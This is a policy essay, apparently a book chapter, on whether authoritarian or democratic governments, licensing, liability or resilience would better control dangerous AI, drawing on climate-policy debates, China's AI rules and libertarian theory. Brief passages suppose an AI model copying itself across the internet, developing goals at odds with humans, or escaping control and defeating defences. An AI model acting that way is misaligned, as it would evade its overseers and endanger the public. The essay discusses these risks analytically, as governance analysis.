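Acting quickly helps only if rulers hear about a danger. In 1983, tests at a Soviet reactor in Lithuania showed that inserting the control rods, which should shut a reactor down, could briefly raise its power. The designers neither fixed the rods in time nor made sure operators elsewhere understood the problem. At Chernobyl in 1986, pressing the emergency shutdown button probably helped cause the explosion. Warnings also get lost in democracies, as when a valve stuck open at an Ohio reactor in 1977 and nobody properly warned the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a similar failure led to a partial meltdown in 1979. The two countries differed most in how they explained the accidents afterwards. A presidential commission published a critical report on Three Mile Island within about seven months.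 Soviet officials mainly blamed Chernobyl's operators, and international experts corrected that account only in 1992.

Authoritarian rulers may also want the dangerous technology for themselves. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons, which came into force in 1975, and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed tainted meat until President Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. The Soviet state had the power to enforce the ban on its own laboratories but chose not to. The United States had also built biological weapons, but President Nixon renounced them in 1969. AI would tempt an autocrat even more than anthrax, because he could use it to watch his subjects and replace soldiers who might refuse his orders.

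### The case for a green Leviathan

Environmental writers have argued about strong rule for half a century. In a 1973 essay, the former American diplomat William Ophuls argued that people competing for scarce resources would ruin their shared environment unless a powerful state restrained them. He borrowed the image of the Leviathan from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought only an absolute ruler could stop people from fighting one another. The economist Robert Heilbroner reached a similar conclusion in *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect* (1974). According to Liberal Currents' *Liberals of the Anthropocene*, Ophuls regretfully saw the choice as "Leviathan or oblivion", while Heilbroner wanted authoritarian planning during a transition to small communities like Greek city-states.

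Democracies then did better on some problems than either man expected. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, American emissions of six common air pollutants fell by 78 percent between 1970 and 2020, while the economy nearly quadrupled. Soviet planners, who faced no voters, diverted the rivers that fed the Aral Sea until most of it dried up. Climate change is a harder test for democracies, because clean air benefits the voters who pay for it, while much of the benefit from cutting carbon dioxide goes to foreigners and to people not yet born.

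David Shearman and Joseph Wayne Smith thought democracy was failing to deal with climate change. In *The Climate Change Challenge and the Failure of Democracy* (2007) they proposed government by specially trained experts, much like Plato's guardians, and pointed to Singapore as an example of competent authoritarian rule. Singapore is small, rich and unusually free of corruption, so its record is weak evidence of what another country would get by abolishing its elections. Turkmenistan is also authoritarian, and satellites have found enormous methane leaks from its gas fields.

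In *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, Mittiga (2021) asked when authoritarian measures would be legitimate, but left open how well they work. He distinguished foundational legitimacy, which requires a government to keep its citizens safe now and in the future, from contingent legitimacy, which requires it to use power in ways its citizens find acceptable. Today, that usually means democracy and individual rights. A government can satisfy both requirements in normal times, but they may conflict in an emergency. Mittiga argued that safety must then come first, because nobody can enjoy rights in a society that has collapsed.

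The measures Mittiga had in mind included censoring climate denial, barring candidates with ties to polluting industries, and letting a panel of experts strike down laws. He would allow them only if no other adequate option remained, they had a reasonable chance of ending the emergency, and they went no further than the danger required. He called the argument a warning to act early, not an endorsement of authoritarianism. A review of his 2024 book, *Climate Change as Political Catastrophe*, points out that he takes no position on whether authoritarian institutions are the only means of preventing disaster.

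The same reasoning applies to AI. If only a surveillance state could prevent an engineered plague, safety would come before privacy. That conclusion depends on whether other kinds of government could prevent it too, which Mittiga's theory cannot establish.

### Replies to the climate argument

In *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2025), Nomi Lazar and Jeremy Wallace answer Mittiga by arguing that emergency powers exist for sudden, temporary dangers that leave no time for ordinary lawmaking. Climate change is urgent, but it will last for generations, so legislatures have time to act. People who want to bypass legislatures therefore believe that democracy *will* not solve the problem, rather than that it *cannot*. They call this a refusal of democracy. Lazar and Wallace add that Weimar Germany's leaders used emergency decrees so often to get around a deadlocked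 parliament that Hitler's decrees looked less unusual.

They also doubt that one country's turn to authoritarian rule could meet the test of necessity, because the climate depends on what all the large emitters do. Global emissions have risen by more than 50 percent since 1992, or about 1.3 percent a year. If a country with 1 percent of the world's emissions became a dictatorship and cut them to zero, it would offset less than one year's average growth. The point is weaker for AI because so few countries have frontier companies that a halt in one country could matter a great deal, although a ruler who stopped American companies would still not stop Chinese ones.

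Mittiga (2025), in *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, replied with the example of an asteroid that will probably hit the Earth at the end of the century unless governments spend decades preventing it. He thinks this would clearly be an emergency, although it is neither sudden nor brief. He is right that a slow danger can justify drastic action, but the example doesn't show why parliaments couldn't order it. He also complained that Lazar and Wallace had associated him with forced abortions because of one line about limiting reproduction, by which he said he meant contraception, education and tax incentives.

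By the end of the exchange, neither side was recommending a dictatorship. Mittiga himself prefers more democracy. He rejects a choice between today's Western governments and China's, and wants mass protest and citizens' assemblies that have real legal power and are ideally chosen by lot. In *A Reply to Our Critics* (2025), Lazar and Wallace deny that they are defending institutions as they stand.

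Their dispute over emergencies is relevant to AI because some AI dangers would be sudden. If a model were copying itself across the internet, officials might have to disconnect data centres within hours. That fits Lazar and Wallace's account, in which a democratic government acts first and then answers to the legislature, the courts and the voters. The account does not fit a licensing system meant to last ten years, because a legislature has time to debate and pass it.

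Hafner-Burton, Mildenberger and colleagues (2025) also dispute the idea that autocrats are free from lobbying. In *Confronting Our Common Enemy*, they argue that regime type is not the main constraint on climate policy, because fossil-fuel interests can capture democratic and autocratic governments alike. In many autocracies the state owns the oil company and relies on its profits, so the industry hardly needs lobbyists.

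### When the ruler is an AI

The Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh brought the two subjects together in *Green Leviathan* (2021). According to Ritter's *Freedom in the Age of Climate Change* (2022), the book opens with an eco-terrorist leaving prison after twenty years. He is delighted to find that people have saved nature, then discovers that they did it by using smart technology to control everyone's behaviour.

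In the most extreme scenario in *Freedom in the Anthropocene* (Coeckelbergh, 2023), AI rules humanity for the good of the planet. Coeckelbergh compares it to Dostoyevsky's Grand Inquisitor, who thinks people find freedom a burden and should let the Church relieve them of it. A milder system would nudge people, for instance by making meatless meals the easiest choice. Nudging leaves people free to choose otherwise, but Coeckelbergh objects that it influences them without engaging their reason.

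Coeckelbergh tries to avoid the choice between doing nothing and techno-authoritarianism by redefining freedom as what people are actually able to do with their lives, such as living to old age and taking part in politics. By this definition, a law against releasing a model that helps people make plagues can increase everyone's freedom overall, even though it restricts the model's developers. The definition doesn't settle how much surveillance the law may use. Berlin warned that rulers who claim to know what people truly want can coerce them in the name of freedom. Coeckelbergh relies on democratic participation to prevent this, but Ritter asks whether strong democratic institutions with a global reach are politically possible.

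The scenario also assumes that the AI ruler would know what was happening. If it relied on reports from officials whose careers depended on meeting its targets, those officials would have the same reasons to lie to it as to a human dictator.

### What cross-country studies have found

Lazar and Wallace say that democracies perform better on climate change, relying partly on studies that Mittiga had cited. Mittiga answers that the evidence is thin and doesn't clearly favour either system. He is closer to the truth about emissions. Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer (2009) compared 185 countries from 1990 to 2004 and found that democracies made stronger political commitments on climate, but that the effect on emissions was ambiguous. Marina Povitkina (2018) studied 144 countries from 1970 to 2011 and found that more democratic countries had lower carbon dioxide emissions only where corruption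 was low.

These studies compare countries that differ in many ways besides their form of government. Rich countries are more often democratic, use more energy and import goods whose emissions are counted in the country that made them. Statistical controls help, but researchers can't assign governments to countries at random, so other differences could still explain the results.

The Covid-19 pandemic tested how governments respond to a sudden danger. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues (2022) examined infections and deaths in 177 countries up to September 2021 and found no link with democracy, while trust was more important. They calculated that Danish levels of trust in government everywhere would have reduced infections worldwide by about 13 percent, and Danish levels of trust between people by 40 percent, if the relationships were causal. Carl Benedikt Frey and colleagues (2020), using mobility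 data from 111 countries, found that autocracies imposed stricter lockdowns, but that democracies were about 20 percent more effective at reducing travel at the same level of strictness. The effect of a stay-at-home order evidently depends on whether people cooperate as well as on how strict it is.

Official figures can make autocracies look better than they are. Luis Martínez (2022) compared reported economic growth in 184 countries with satellite measurements of their lights at night, and estimated that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35 percent. At that rate, a government whose economy grew by 3 percent would report about 4 percent. Lazar and Wallace describe Chinese officials switching off pollution monitors on bad days or placing them where the air was clean. The central government knew about this and began to automate the monitors. Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2022)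 found that reported levels of one pollutant rose by 35 percent immediately after automation. An autocracy can therefore correct some false reporting, at least when its leaders want accurate data and sensors can collect it.

China's pandemic record shows both strengths and weaknesses of authoritarian control. Strict controls kept deaths very low for almost three years. Then, in December 2022, the government abruptly dropped most of them, although many old people lacked booster shots. It reported about 60,000 deaths in hospitals over the next five weeks. Hong Xiao and colleagues (2023) used university obituaries and internet searches to estimate 1.87 million excess deaths in two months, with a range from 0.7 to 4.4 million. The central estimate is about 0.13 percent of China's population, compared with the 0.33 percent of Americans who had officially died of Covid by then. But New Zealand,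 a democracy that also closed its borders, had almost no excess deaths over the first three years, and held a national election in 2020. Its record shows that strict controls don't require an authoritarian government, although being a remote country of five million people made the job easier.

### China's rules for AI

China regulates AI services more tightly than the United States does, with binding rules. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion have had to register them with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The same rules protect delivery workers from unreasonable schedules and let users switch off personalised recommendations. Rules on deepfakes followed in January 2023, and rules on generative AI in August 2023. Companies must pass a security assessment before offering many of these services to the public, and since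 September 2025 they have had to label AI-generated content. A revised Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 also mentions AI.

China's AI rules protect both consumers and the Communist Party. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) quotes the draft rules on generative AI, which banned "any content that subverts state power", and argues that China's leaders see widely available AI as an even greater threat to the regime than the internet. A technical document from 2024, which later became a national standard, lists 31 risks. They include discrimination and breaches of privacy, but the first group is violations of "core socialist values". Developers must write at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and it has to refuse at least 95 percent of them. They must write another 500 that it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5 percent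 of those, so a model can't pass by refusing every question.

A 5 percent failure rate may be acceptable for political censorship, because censors can delete an embarrassing answer before many people see it. But a single answer explaining how to make a plague could be enough to cause a catastrophe, so a regulator that wanted to prevent catastrophes would need a much harder test.

Police enforce limits on speech as well. People's Daily Online's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* reports that police in Jiangsu province detained a man for using AI to spread a false story that two officials had been punished for misconduct. Many democracies have laws against defamation, but detaining people for false claims about officials will also discourage true ones.

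On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, promised to speed up a broader AI law. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*, a Vietnamese report, says the official responsible, Wang Ruomeng, described safety standards covering AI systems from development to use. Developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and security flaws. The government plans to ease compliance with transition periods and "sandboxes", where companies can experiment under supervision.

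Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) notes that China still has no national law devoted to AI. The State Council had put one on its legislative plan in 2023. The European Union, with 27 governments and an elected parliament, took a little over three years to turn a proposal into its AI Act. China's regulators issue narrower rules quickly, but its leaders have been no faster than the EU at agreeing on a comprehensive law.

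### The capacity to enforce and the will to limit

Authoritarian and democratic governments can both make a handful of large AI companies obey quickly. In China, several leading chatbots stopped answering questions about photographs during the national university entrance exams in June 2025, so that students couldn't use them to cheat. In 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw two models in an evening.

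China's leaders take the danger of AI seriously, but they may not want to limit their most capable systems. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that an official safety framework warns of a self-accelerating trend in AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) describes a stronger warning published in mid-November by *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. But the *Qiushi* essay didn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

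Chinese state media were hostile when American AI leaders proposed slowing down in September. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes *China Daily* calling the idea a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. This suspicion is understandable, since the companies asking for restraint were ahead. But it means that Chinese leaders see frontier AI as a source of national power, which makes them reluctant to limit it.

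The Chinese government controls what a chatbot may say about the Party much more tightly than it controls the release of the model itself. Between the draft and the final version of the 2023 measures, regulators exempted AI that companies develop without offering it to the public. A company can therefore train a powerful model in private without passing the test required for a public chatbot. The planning agency also promised to keep encouraging open AI development until 2030, and Chinese companies have released many of their best models with open weights.

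Like China's leaders, American leaders have been reluctant to limit a technology they regard as strategic. But American voters who want stricter limits can campaign for them, sue companies and elect someone else, while Chinese citizens depend on the Party to change its policy.

The Chinese Communist Party might control dangerous AI better than a democracy would. An AI system that escaped human control would threaten the Party along with everyone else, so the rulers and the public largely share an interest in preventing it. The Party could also order a halt faster than Congress could pass a law. To do so in time, its leaders would have to hear about the danger from engineers whose managers had promised those leaders success. The disclosure duties announced in November could help. But engineers may still hesitate to report a dangerous model because they remember Li Wenliang, a doctor whom Wuhan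 police reprimanded in January 2020 after he warned colleagues about a new illness.

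## Libertarian objections and alternatives to licensing

Licensing lets officials decide what people may build, whether in a democracy or in China. Most libertarians would rather let people build without permission and make them pay for any harm they cause. This kind of liability works well for ordinary products, but it is harder to defend when a product could kill so many people that its maker could not pay for the harm.

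### Permissionless innovation

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that inventors should not need official permission to try something new, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to show that the invention will do serious harm. He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which inventors must first prove that their products are safe.

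Thierer argues mainly that the harm from a ban is hard to see, because nobody misses an invention that never appeared. Until about 1990, for example, rules barred most commercial use of the Internet. A 1982 handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that it was illegal to send email for profit over the ARPAnet, the Internet's forerunner. The officials responsible meant well but could not have imagined search engines or online shops. Thierer also thinks people make technology safer by using it and learning from mistakes, so a regulator who forbids mistakes may also prevent improvements.

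Thierer's rule allows precautions if regulators can show that a technology could have irreversible, immediate and catastrophic consequences, according to Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) also concedes that autonomous weapons may need some precautionary rules. His dispute with supporters of licensing is therefore partly about evidence. But the company that builds a model holds most of the evidence about it, and regulators can't make their case without seeing the test results. Thierer's rule therefore seems to require companies at least to disclose those results.

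Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that a risk can justify action even if nobody can quantify it. *Big bang, low bar* (2023) argues similarly that the greater the possible damage, the less evidence people should need before taking a danger seriously. That is a good reason to investigate early but a weaker reason to ban something, since anyone can describe a disaster terrible enough to justify almost any ban.

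In the 2023 study, Thierer criticises global control most strongly. He asks who would set up, pay for and run a worldwide surveillance system, and doubts that rogue states would comply with it. He also expects it to discourage useful research, because the same science supports harmless and harmful machines. These are serious objections to Bostrom's panopticon, though Thierer overstates Bostrom's support for it. They are much weaker against a national licence for a few large companies. Thierer would rely instead on constant communication between countries, professional norms and informal agreements, but a government that ignores treaties will presumably ignore norms too.

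### Nozick and the price of risk

Suppose a developer wants to release a very useful model that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people. The expected number of deaths is 1,000. If each of the world's 8.2 billion people is equally likely to be a victim, each person's chance of dying is about 1 in 8.2 million. The average American's chance of dying in traffic on a given day is more than twice that.

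This case is difficult for libertarians who believe in natural rights. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick observed that the natural-rights tradition treats even the theft of a penny as a violation. If imposing a tiny risk of death is also a violation, almost everything is forbidden. *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem* gives the example of lighting a fire, which would require the consent of everyone the smoke might affect. If some risks are permissible, there must be a limit, and Nozick found it hard to imagine a principled way to set one.

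Nozick considered multiplying the probability of harm to a person by its severity, and forbidding acts that exceed a fixed value. The developer's model looks safer than traffic by that test, because the test considers each potential victim separately and ignores how many there are. But Nozick recognized that small risks can add up. If 100 developers each release such a model, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.5 percent, although each person's risk is still only about 1 in 82,000. Stopping a few of them might be enough, but Nozick admitted that a society without a central authority has nobody entitled to choose which ones.

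Nozick set out three possible responses to a risky act. One can price them for this developer by valuing each life at $10 million, slightly less than US agencies do.

- **Let the developer go ahead and pay everyone at risk.** Each person would get about $1.22, and the total would be $10 billion. A very large company could afford that, but finding and paying 8.2 billion people might cost more than the payments themselves.
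- **Let the developer go ahead and pay only the victims.** Usually the developer would owe nothing, but in a catastrophe it would owe $10 trillion, mostly to the families of the dead.
- **Forbid the release, even though it would probably harm nobody.**

Nozick was uneasy about forbidding every act that a person can't afford to insure, because a society that did so would hardly be free. But he also asked why some people should bear the costs of other people's freedom. This developer could not pay its victims, so Nozick's reasoning gives a libertarian a good case for stopping the release. He added that people fear some acts even when they know they will be compensated, and that those who escape harm are not compensated for their fear.

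Nozick also considered what society owes the person it stops. An epileptic might drive all his life without hurting anyone. If other people forbid him to drive in order to protect themselves, Nozick thought they should compensate him for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis. He thought they owed no compensation to someone who plays Russian roulette with other people's lives, or to a factory owner who wants to use an unusually dangerous process, because these activities, unlike driving, are not a normal and important part of life.

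The developer in the example resembles the factory owner, so the public would owe it nothing. But a student or journalist who uses an ordinary computer is more like the driver. If AI rules restricted personal computers, the same principle might require the government to compensate those users, for example with cheap access to a safe model. Nozick knew the distinction is hard to draw, because the factory owner could say that he was just earning a living.

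*Rights and Risk* (1986) concludes that rights-based theories, by their very nature, can't deal with risk satisfactorily. Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, suggests redefining risk so that it depends on what would normally happen as well as on probability. This might explain why careful driving is acceptable, but it's less helpful for a new kind of AI, because nobody yet knows what normally happens when a company releases one.

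### Hayek's test for a licence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* notes that Hayek, by contrast, was unsympathetic to natural-rights theory. He cared more about how governments use their power. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he argued that they should act through rules announced in advance, so that people can predict when officials will use force against them. He distrusted official discretion because it makes people depend on an official's goodwill.

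Friedrich Hayek accepted some safety laws and even some licences. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he allowed that a government might license people who sell poisons or firearms, provided that everyone who met the published requirements was entitled to a licence and an independent court could enforce that right. The unpublished framework that American officials used for AI models in 2026 fails both conditions, but a statute with clear requirements might meet them.

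The main difficulty is writing clear requirements. A law could forbid releasing any model with more than a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people, but nobody can measure that chance. If one expert says one in a thousand and another says one in 100,000, whoever chooses between them decides the case. A limit on the computation used in training is easy to measure and treats everyone alike, but it restricts harmless large models and misses dangerous small ones. Hayek's reasoning favours the computation limit, though it is cruder. A published test of what a model can do would be a reasonable compromise if companies could repeat it themselves.

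The computer scientist Julian Togelius, in *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms* (2023), doubts that any such rule would last. AI researchers have repeatedly achieved similar results by very different methods, so if a law restricts one, they will turn to another. The legal definition of advanced AI would have to keep changing, which would give officials back the discretion the rule was meant to remove. Togelius expects effective regulation to end with an agency monitoring what people compute on their own devices. That doesn't follow while frontier models still need huge data centres, but he's right that a fixed definition would become outdated.

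### Howard's argument about unequal access

Howard's main objection is that licensing would create the dangerous concentration of power it is supposed to prevent. Because nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe, a strict regulator will let the public use it only through a restricted service. The developer's staff can study the full model, retrain it and use it to build the next one, so their lead will grow.

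Howard expects everyone who wants power to seek the full model by any means available. In 2023 he estimated that training one cost about $100 million, when each of the world's 2,000 largest companies had annual revenue of at least $7 billion. Others could bribe an employee, steal the file or get themselves appointed to the agency that controls it. Law-abiding people would go without the model while spies and criminals obtained it, he argues, so society would face misuse without the tools to defend itself.

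Howard would regulate the use of AI but not its development. Anyone who connected a model to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some uses would need safety checks beforehand. He argues that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But if the developer publishes a dangerous model, or someone steals it, regulators may have no practical way to control its use. Howard's case for waiting also relied on a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1 percent. Most of Anthropic's staff would presumably think that figure much too low.

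Licensing is only one cause of unequal access. Training now costs so much that few organisations could build a frontier model even if no law stopped them, and a company can keep its best model to itself. The high cost weakens Howard's claim that controls are pointless, but it strengthens his warning about the few companies that can afford training. A licensing law could address that concern by requiring these companies to serve all customers on equal terms and to give independent researchers fuller access.

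### Open models as a check on power

Howard would spread access much further by encouraging open-weight models. A newspaper with its own copy of a model could keep using it even if the developer closed the newspaper's account. Outside researchers could look for hidden flaws, and society would not depend on a few systems that might all fail in the same way. Open-source software is a good precedent because most websites run on programs that anyone can inspect and copy.

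Anyone can download a published model, but how much they can do with it depends on how many chips they have. A company with a million chips can run roughly a thousand times as many copies as a university with a thousand chips. Open models therefore do more to prevent people from being shut out than to equalise influence. They also depend on somebody with enough money choosing to publish them.

The more serious problem is that publication is irreversible. Howard accepts that an open model can never offer the same guarantees as a restricted service, because anyone can retrain it for another purpose. He expects people who want to protect society to outnumber those who want to harm it. Greater numbers may be enough in computer security, but not against an engineered disease, which a single attacker could release.

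One compromise would be to give defenders the strongest models first and allow open versions later, once the models have been tested and defences have improved. This would preserve a fairly capable alternative to the leading companies, whereas Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models.

### Tabarrok's argument about incentives

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Tabarrok (2024) argues that governments have the wrong incentives to control AI. He points out that most victims of a global catastrophe would be foreigners or people not yet born, who cannot vote in the next election. Governments also want powerful weapons and the support of well-organised groups. He therefore expects them to restrict useful civilian AI while racing to build military AI.

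His main example is nuclear technology, where governments regulated civilian reactors strictly while building tens of thousands of bombs. The US government's attempt in 2026 to punish Anthropic for limiting military uses of its model also fits his prediction. He doubts that even a successful campaign for AI safety would end well. When Altman testified to Congress in 2023 about the dangers of advanced AI, one senator assumed he was talking about jobs, and others asked about royalties for musicians.

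Tabarrok also compares AI safety with the environmental movement of the 1970s, which won passage of the National Environmental Policy Act. The act requires federal agencies to study the effects of projects before approving them. He says it now exempts some oil and gas projects but delays solar and wind farms. This is a fair warning about slow permits, but the movement also won limits on air pollution, and emissions of the main pollutants have since fallen steeply. Its record suggests that a law with a measurable goal can work much better than one that mainly requires paperwork.

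One reader asked why people who distrust politicians for thinking only about the next election should trust companies that think only about the next quarter. Tabarrok answered that an asset's price reflects its future value, so even a farmer about to retire has a reason not to ruin his soil, because he wants to sell the farm. The argument holds for soil, but a company's share price can't fall below zero. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, its owners lose no more if it kills a million people than if it kills ten thousand.

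Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, replied that supporters of regulation know it often goes wrong but think the alternative is worse. He wanted targeted rules, starting with a requirement that companies tell the public what their most advanced systems can do. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, however, thought that rules strict enough to satisfy the most worried people might cause a catastrophe, either through totalitarian rule or because governments turned out to be worse than companies at making AI safe.

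Another participant, Matthew Barnett, pointed out that delay can also lead to deaths. About 57 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 0.7 percent, die each year. If advanced AI would soon prevent all of these deaths, a one-year pause is worthwhile for people now alive only if it reduces their risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by more than 0.7 percentage points. This calculation assumes that AI would end nearly all deaths almost at once. If AI prevented only a tenth of them, the threshold would be 0.07 points.

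### Charges of totalitarianism

Some critics go further and call AI safety proposals totalitarian. In *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*, published in From the New World, Brian Chau says that *Frontier AI Regulation*, the paper Howard was also answering, concludes that "total authoritarianism" is necessary. The passages Howard quotes from the paper propose only safety standards, penalties and possible licences.

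Chau ends with his own parody of the paper, a sentence in quotation marks that calls for "totalitarian crackdowns". He also concedes that the paper's plan targets AI and hardware companies rather than normal users, and that legislators, voters or courts could stop it. A government that any of these can stop is not authoritarian, let alone totalitarian. His better point is that a regulator with power over a few companies could pressure them to censor their customers.

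Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* criticises two proposals from 2024, including a California bill, S.B. 1047. It says the bill would have made developers prove that a model could never cause critical damage. This is an exaggeration. An amended version required "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than certainty. The version the legislature passed required reasonable care, did not require a licence, and dropped the new regulatory division that Reason feared. The governor vetoed it.

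Reason has a stronger case against the other proposal, a draft federal law from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. By Reason's account, an administrator could have shut down the frontier AI industry for six months on his own authority, and could have seized computers if the president declared an emergency. The draft would also have made rules easier to tighten than to loosen, limited judicial review and funded the agency from its own fines and fees. If that description is accurate, the draft would have made it harder for the courts and Congress to check the agency, and it would be fair to call those provisions authoritarian. No member of Congress had sponsored the draft when Reason wrote about it.

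### Liability and insurance

The traditional libertarian alternative to licensing is to make people pay for the damage they do. A company that expects to pay has a reason to be careful, and a court can look at what happened instead of guessing beforehand. But this works only if the company can afford the damages.

Suppose the developer is worth $1 trillion and the worst outcome of a release would cause $10 trillion in damage. Its shareholders can lose their investment but do not have to pay the remaining $9 trillion. If the chance of that outcome is one in a thousand, the expected damage is $10 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is only $1 billion. If they expect to earn $3 billion from the release, it is worthwhile for them even though it may be very bad for everyone else.

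Compulsory insurance would in principle correct this, because the insurer would charge at least $10 billion to cover the full risk. But no insurer could pay such a claim. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, have roughly $700 billion in capital, about a fourteenth of what the victims would be owed. American nuclear power is an example of how governments handle such cases. Under a law passed in 1957, reactor owners must buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund after an accident. Together these would provide about $16 billion, enough for 1,600 deaths at $10 million each. Beyond that, the owners' liability ends and Congress decides what to do, so either taxpayers cover the remaining loss or the victims go uncompensated.

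The law professor Gabriel Weil suggests charging companies extra for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. In this example, the missing $9 trillion represents an expected cost of $9 billion. If the same carelessness also has a one-in-ten chance of causing a minor accident, a court could add $90 billion to the damages for that accident. The company could pay this, and its expected cost would rise by the missing $9 billion. But this works only if a minor accident happens before the catastrophe, and a judge or jury would have to estimate the risk that Hayek's official found hard to measure.

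It is also unclear who should pay. Howard would usually hold the user responsible and spare the toolmaker, but a terrorist who starts a plague can't pay a trillion dollars in damages and may be dead. Other harms are spread too widely for any individual to sue. Nozick gave the example of a polluter who costs every American twenty cents, and thought lawyers might sue on behalf of the whole public. Kolt (2024) similarly argues that AI companies don't bear the losses from damage to political institutions or public information.

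Liability is still valuable for accidents that a company can pay for, and insurers could reward good safety practices with lower premiums. But if the law forbids a company to operate without insurance, the insurer's approval becomes a kind of licence. Competition between insurers might make that system less political than a government agency, but companies would still need permission to operate. An insurer whose own losses are limited would also have too little reason to worry about the worst disasters.

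### Defensive technology and resilience

If liability fails because the damage is too large, another approach is to reduce the damage. Buterin calls his version "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He wants to speed up inventions that protect everyone without giving anyone control over others. His examples include cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines against pandemics, software mathematically proven to be free of certain flaws, and tools that help the public judge disputed claims.

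This programme suits libertarians because it doesn't require officials to decide who can be trusted with AI. But private buyers will buy too few air filters, because a company that sells one to an office can't charge the rest of the city for the infections it prevents. Governments would probably have to subsidise such defences or require them in public buildings. That would raise taxes and add building rules, but it would give the state far less power over individuals than monitoring their computers would.

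In a January 2025 essay, Buterin went beyond defence and considered a temporary worldwide pause in case the danger became urgent. Industrial AI chips would need digital signatures from three international bodies every week to keep running. The same signatures would work for every chip, so officials could not stop one company while letting a favoured rival continue. This design would answer much of Hayek's objection to discretion. But it would still be strict regulation, and the three bodies would have enormous power over the world economy.

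In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also want stronger defences, but they are not libertarians. They call for serious reform of public institutions and accept that slowing a technology can give society valuable time. They expect AI to transform society, but think people and organisations will adopt it more slowly than its abilities improve. Because they also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they favour a broad set of defences over relying on safe models or restricted access. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of these defences.

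To become more resilient, a hospital might keep paper procedures for when its AI system fails, and a bank might test whether it could survive losing its main software supplier. Such measures would be useful whether the cause was an AI attack, an accident or an ordinary power cut, so people who disagree about superintelligence can support them. ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to societal resilience. But the more than 50 experts ITPro asked could not fully agree on what "AI resilience" means. Without a clearer definition, companies could easily relabel ordinary products and claim to be making society safer.

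Businesses may also have too little reason to prepare. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can protect against its risks. A power company saves money by removing a manual backup, but its customers bear much of the cost of a long blackout. Governments may therefore need to require backups and regular tests. Howard accepts this kind of regulation, which covers how companies use AI and does not require a licence to develop a model.

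Resilience could also make liability work better. If vaccines, filters and emergency plans reduced the developer's worst case from a million deaths to 100,000, the damages would fall from $10 trillion to $1 trillion, which is the company's entire value. Its shareholders would then bear the full expected cost of the risk. But this works only for dangers the defences can contain. An AI system capable of defeating them may leave no court to award damages or anyone to collect them.

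## Whether unregulated AI would leave democracy intact

Power would shift even if governments left AI alone. Companies, armies and officials would keep adopting AI, and some of them could become strong enough to end democracy even without regulation. Opponents of licensing mostly fear what governments would do with it. The four-premise argument that control will harm democracy includes only the danger from control, so it can't show that weak regulation is safer.

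### The narrow corridor

The idea of a narrow corridor between a despotic state and an absent one comes from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's book *The Narrow Corridor* (2019). They argue that a country stays in the corridor only while the state and society are about equally strong, so each has to keep getting stronger to match the other. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who runs as fast as she can to stay in the same place. For example, a more powerful tax office is compatible with liberty if courts, unions and newspapers become more powerful too.

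A legislature can't use the theory to decide how much AI regulation is right, because nobody can measure the corridor's width. But the theory explains why a country can lose its liberty by doing nothing while technology strengthens one side. Bullock and colleagues look for this effect at three levels of government.

AI could remove the leniency of individual officials that makes many laws tolerable. In 2022, after US regulators objected, Tesla recalled software that let its cars roll slowly through some stop signs. Human drivers do this every day and the police mostly ignore it, but with cheap AI monitoring they could punish every driver who does it. AI could also make officials fairer. The US tax agency often audits low earners who claim a particular tax credit, partly because crude software can check their simple returns. With better software, the agency could also examine the complicated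 returns of the rich.

One AI system could do the work of a whole agency by running many copies of itself. Whoever wrote its instructions would then control everything the agency did. Bullock and colleagues conclude that unless governments deliberately spread this control, very few people will make the decisions, and that this would be incompatible with a free society.

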